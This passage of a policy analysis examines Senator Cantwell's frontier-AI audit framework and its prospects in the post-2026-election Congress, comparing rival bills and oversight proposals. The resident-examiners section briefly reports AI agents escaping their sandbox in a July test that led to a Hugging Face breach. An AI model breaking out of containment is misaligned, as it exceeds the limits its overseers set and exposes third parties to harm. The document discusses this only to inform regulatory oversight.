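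Criminal penalties should be rarer still. If engineers could go to prison for honest mistakes, they would stop keeping the written records that investigators need. The case for criminal penalties is much stronger when executives knowingly hide an incident or order staff to destroy the records. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so a false report to the Commerce Department could lead to prosecution even if the bill had only civil penalties. Failing to report is harder to prosecute, so a new offense in Cantwell's bill would be most useful there.

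## From framework to law: Congress after the 2026 election

Democrats won both the Senate and the House on November 3, four weeks after Cantwell published her framework. They needed a net gain of four Senate seats and won in some of the country's most conservative states, including Iowa, Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators to 44 Republicans, and 256 Democratic representatives to 169 Republicans, in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The count omits one Senate seat and ten House seats, so it is consistent with the 56 to 44 Senate majority that Lau and colleagues reported.

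AI was newly prominent in the campaign. WilmerHale noted that candidates from both parties ran on worries about AI-related job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Cantwell's fifth principle covers jobs and children. Few voters seem to have asked for an audit of frontier models before release. The election gave her party the power to pursue such an audit, but the new members may feel pressure to deal with chatbots and electricity bills first.

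### Who will run the Commerce Committee

Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and will probably chair it from January 2027. The Senate doesn't formally fill its committees until the new Congress meets, and parties sometimes reassign members, so her chairmanship was still unconfirmed in early December.

As chair, she could schedule hearings and markups, which Cruz controls now. Her party would have a majority on the committee and could approve a bill without Republican votes. Cruz could slow her down with amendments, as he did in 2024, but he could no longer keep a bill off the agenda.

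Cantwell could also press parts of the framework through oversight, without passing a bill. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how agencies handle AI. It expects them to ask how the mission of the NIST center that tests models has changed through two renamings, which evaluations the center now does, and whether turnover among its leaders and staff has weakened it. The answers would help Cantwell judge how soon NIST could write binding standards. She could also ask for the evaluation framework that the White House kept private in August.

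The firm also expects lawmakers to question developers about how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that their promises match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a promised outside audit never happened, a chief executive who signed the September accord might have to explain why under oath. That would give the accord some of the force it lacks, but it could also lead companies to promise less next time.

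### What a bill would need

The Democratic committee aide who spoke to Roll Call in October referred to discussions "as we turn this into a bill" and to bringing others on board, but named no cosponsors and gave no date. Rounds, who signed Cantwell's October letter to the White House, is probably the most obvious Republican to ask to cosponsor.

Once Cantwell has a text, the committee must approve it before it goes to the full Senate. If all 56 Democrats supported the bill, she would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley wants mandatory testing before deployment, Young worked with her on the voluntary bills, and Kennedy has proposed a kill switch. She could plausibly approach all three, but none has endorsed her audit. Tillis, another possible ally, is retiring, and the Democrat Roy Cooper won his seat.

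Democratic votes aren't guaranteed either. Some of the new senators will represent states that Trump won easily, and they may not want one of their first big votes to be for an audit that opponents would call a new federal licensing system.

The House should be easier because a simple majority can pass a bill there. But both chambers have to pass the same text, and House members already have their own detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act.

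The bill would then go to Trump, who has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to PBS News. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, by WilmerHale's count, up to 34 Republican representatives. Republicans rarely break with Trump in such numbers, and a serious AI accident is probably the event most likely to change that.

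Democrats could try to avoid a veto of a standalone bill by adding the audit to one the president needs, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed a defense bill in his first term and Congress overrode him, so this route can work. The defense bill suits the parts of the framework on weapons and cyber defense better than those on hiring software or schoolchildren. A budget bill would avoid the 60-vote requirement, but Senate rules largely limit such bills to taxes and spending, so it could fund more testers at NIST but probably couldn't require a company to pass an audit.

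Republicans control both chambers until January. A deal before then would let them shape the text while they still run the committees, which gives Democrats a reason to wait. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Cato's case for a light-touch law

In his Cato post of November 13, Londono saw divided government as a chance for a law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" regulation, he argued, but their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch.

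He is right about the votes. The president would have plenty of reasons to reject a bill containing everything in Cantwell's six principles, and fewer if the bill covered only catastrophic risk.

But a narrow law can still be strict for the companies it covers. Congress could require audits of only the few most capable models, and only for the gravest risks, and still forbid their release until they passed. Trump might veto such a law, because requiring a developer to pass an audit before release is close to the preclearance that his June order ruled out.

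The September accord offers a possible way around this. Democrats could write a bill that requires the outside audits the six companies promised, sets a common standard for those audits and requires that the results go to the government. Trump could veto it, but he would be refusing to put into law an agreement he had celebrated. Cantwell would have to give up the release gate, at least for now.

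The veto also puts less pressure on Democrats than Londono's argument implies. If no bill passes, the state laws stay in force, and many Democrats would prefer that to a weak federal law that overrides them. Republicans who want a single national standard therefore have a reason to compromise too.

### Support and criticism from outside Congress

An earlier Cato post, Londono's response of October 9, directly criticizes the framework, focusing on state laws. Much of the other support is for similar ideas rather than for Cantwell's document. The groups behind ARI's September letter to Senate leaders are likely allies, since her framework would meet their demands for binding standards and independent audits. They range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and that breadth could help Cantwell win Republican support.

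OpenAI's position is less clear. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and would work with other developers on industry standards, as LaCasse reported. He also backed global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Because OpenAI accepts slower progress in principle, it has a weaker case against a month's delay for an audit.

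OpenAI gave more detail in a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The paper supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, along with independent assessments. It also asks governments to give cyber defenders access to advanced AI, much as Cantwell's fourth principle does. OpenAI would extend security duties beyond developers to companies that host models or build products on them, and to users. This is sensible, since an agent can do damage through a badly secured server that its developer doesn't run.

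OpenAI wants governments to adopt "consensus safeguards" now and strengthen them as they learn. That could produce a law sooner than Cantwell's approach would, but Congress might pass the easy part and then lose interest. If she accepts a first law like this, she could ask for it to include an expiry date or a deadline for NIST to propose the next set of requirements.

### The competing bills

Several plans in Congress overlap with the framework, and all would need floor time in 2027. The table compares them with Cantwell's proposals for frontier models.

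| Plan | Where it agrees with Cantwell | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Outside audits, public disclosure and incident reporting | Audits the company at intervals, with no audit to pass before each release; displaces some state laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft (Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz) | Legal duties on developers and a government power to stop unsafe models | Relies on a duty of care, apparently without binding NIST standards or a compulsory audit |
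| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal testing of advanced models | Gives the testing to the Energy Department |
| Warner's bill | Enforceable standards and incident reporting | Creates a new board in the Commerce Department to set the standards |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin stressed that it targets only a handful of companies. Its Republican sponsors could make it easier for other Republicans to support a version in 2027, and Cantwell could use its definitions and reporting rules instead of drafting her own. But Democrats will control the House by then and may see less reason to accept the bill's limits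 on state law.

The Senate negotiators' draft has lost much of its procedural advantage. Thune could have brought it to the floor as majority leader, but a Democrat will control the schedule from January. The draft is still a useful record of what two senior Republicans were prepared to discuss, particularly a power to block unsafe models. That concession would matter more to Cantwell than many of the details in dispute.

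Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in mid-September. The two senators' disagreement with Cantwell over which department should do the testing looks easy to settle. NIST could write the standards and the national laboratories could run the weapons tests, which is close to the division she has described.

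### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short document that circulated in November, offers a different way to check on developers. It names no author, lawmaker or organization as its issuer. Like Cantwell's framework, it is a policy outline without legislative language. Most of its ideas come from how the government manages nuclear material, dangerous germs and weapons.

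The first part is the common hazard scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST would set the levels with the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies, and they would test the scale against real incidents. The scale draws on the nuclear hazard categories and on the biosafety levels laboratories use to decide how to handle different microbes.

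Cantwell's risk-based standards would do much the same, and a numbered scale would make them easier to explain to the public. The comparison with nuclear facilities is imperfect because an inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, while a model's danger changes when someone gives it new tools or runs a thousand copies together. Developers would need to recheck a model's level whenever they changed how they used it.

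The second part would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies building the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while developers were still building a system. They would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. Large banks and nuclear plants already have on-site federal examiners, and the Pentagon keeps staff in its contractors' factories.

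Resident examiners could catch dangers that an audit just before release would miss. Before the July test that led to the Hugging Face breach, an examiner inside OpenAI could have asked what would happen if the agents escaped their sandbox.

Resident examiners who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its view of what is normal, which is why the nuclear regulator limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. They might also notice a danger but fail to get it fixed. Federal supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't force it to fix them in time. The document leaves open whether an examiner could halt a test or a release, and a bill would have to settle that. Cantwell's audit has a clearer consequence, since a model that fails can't go on sale. The two would work well together, with the resident team doing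 much of the auditor's preparation.

The third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, a subject largely absent from Cantwell's six principles. These systems would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability. According to the document, legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies even from responsibility for foreseeable failures. Congress could add this part directly to the defense bill, so it may have a better chance of becoming law than the rest.

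### A select committee on AI

Cantwell may also have to compete for control of AI policy. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate it (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea was still under consideration after the election. On November 20, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

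LaCasse wrote in September that House Democrats Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California were pushing for a similar plan, a select committee with subpoena power, and that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Resistance was likely to come from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share that work.

The effect on Cantwell depends on the powers the Senate gives such a committee. Some select committees can only investigate and make recommendations, while others can send bills to the floor. An investigative committee could help her by gathering evidence on incidents and bringing together subjects her own committee doesn't control, such as worker training. One with power over legislation could take control of the framework's most important parts from her. It would also need members, staff and rules before it could start, which the Commerce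 Committee already has.
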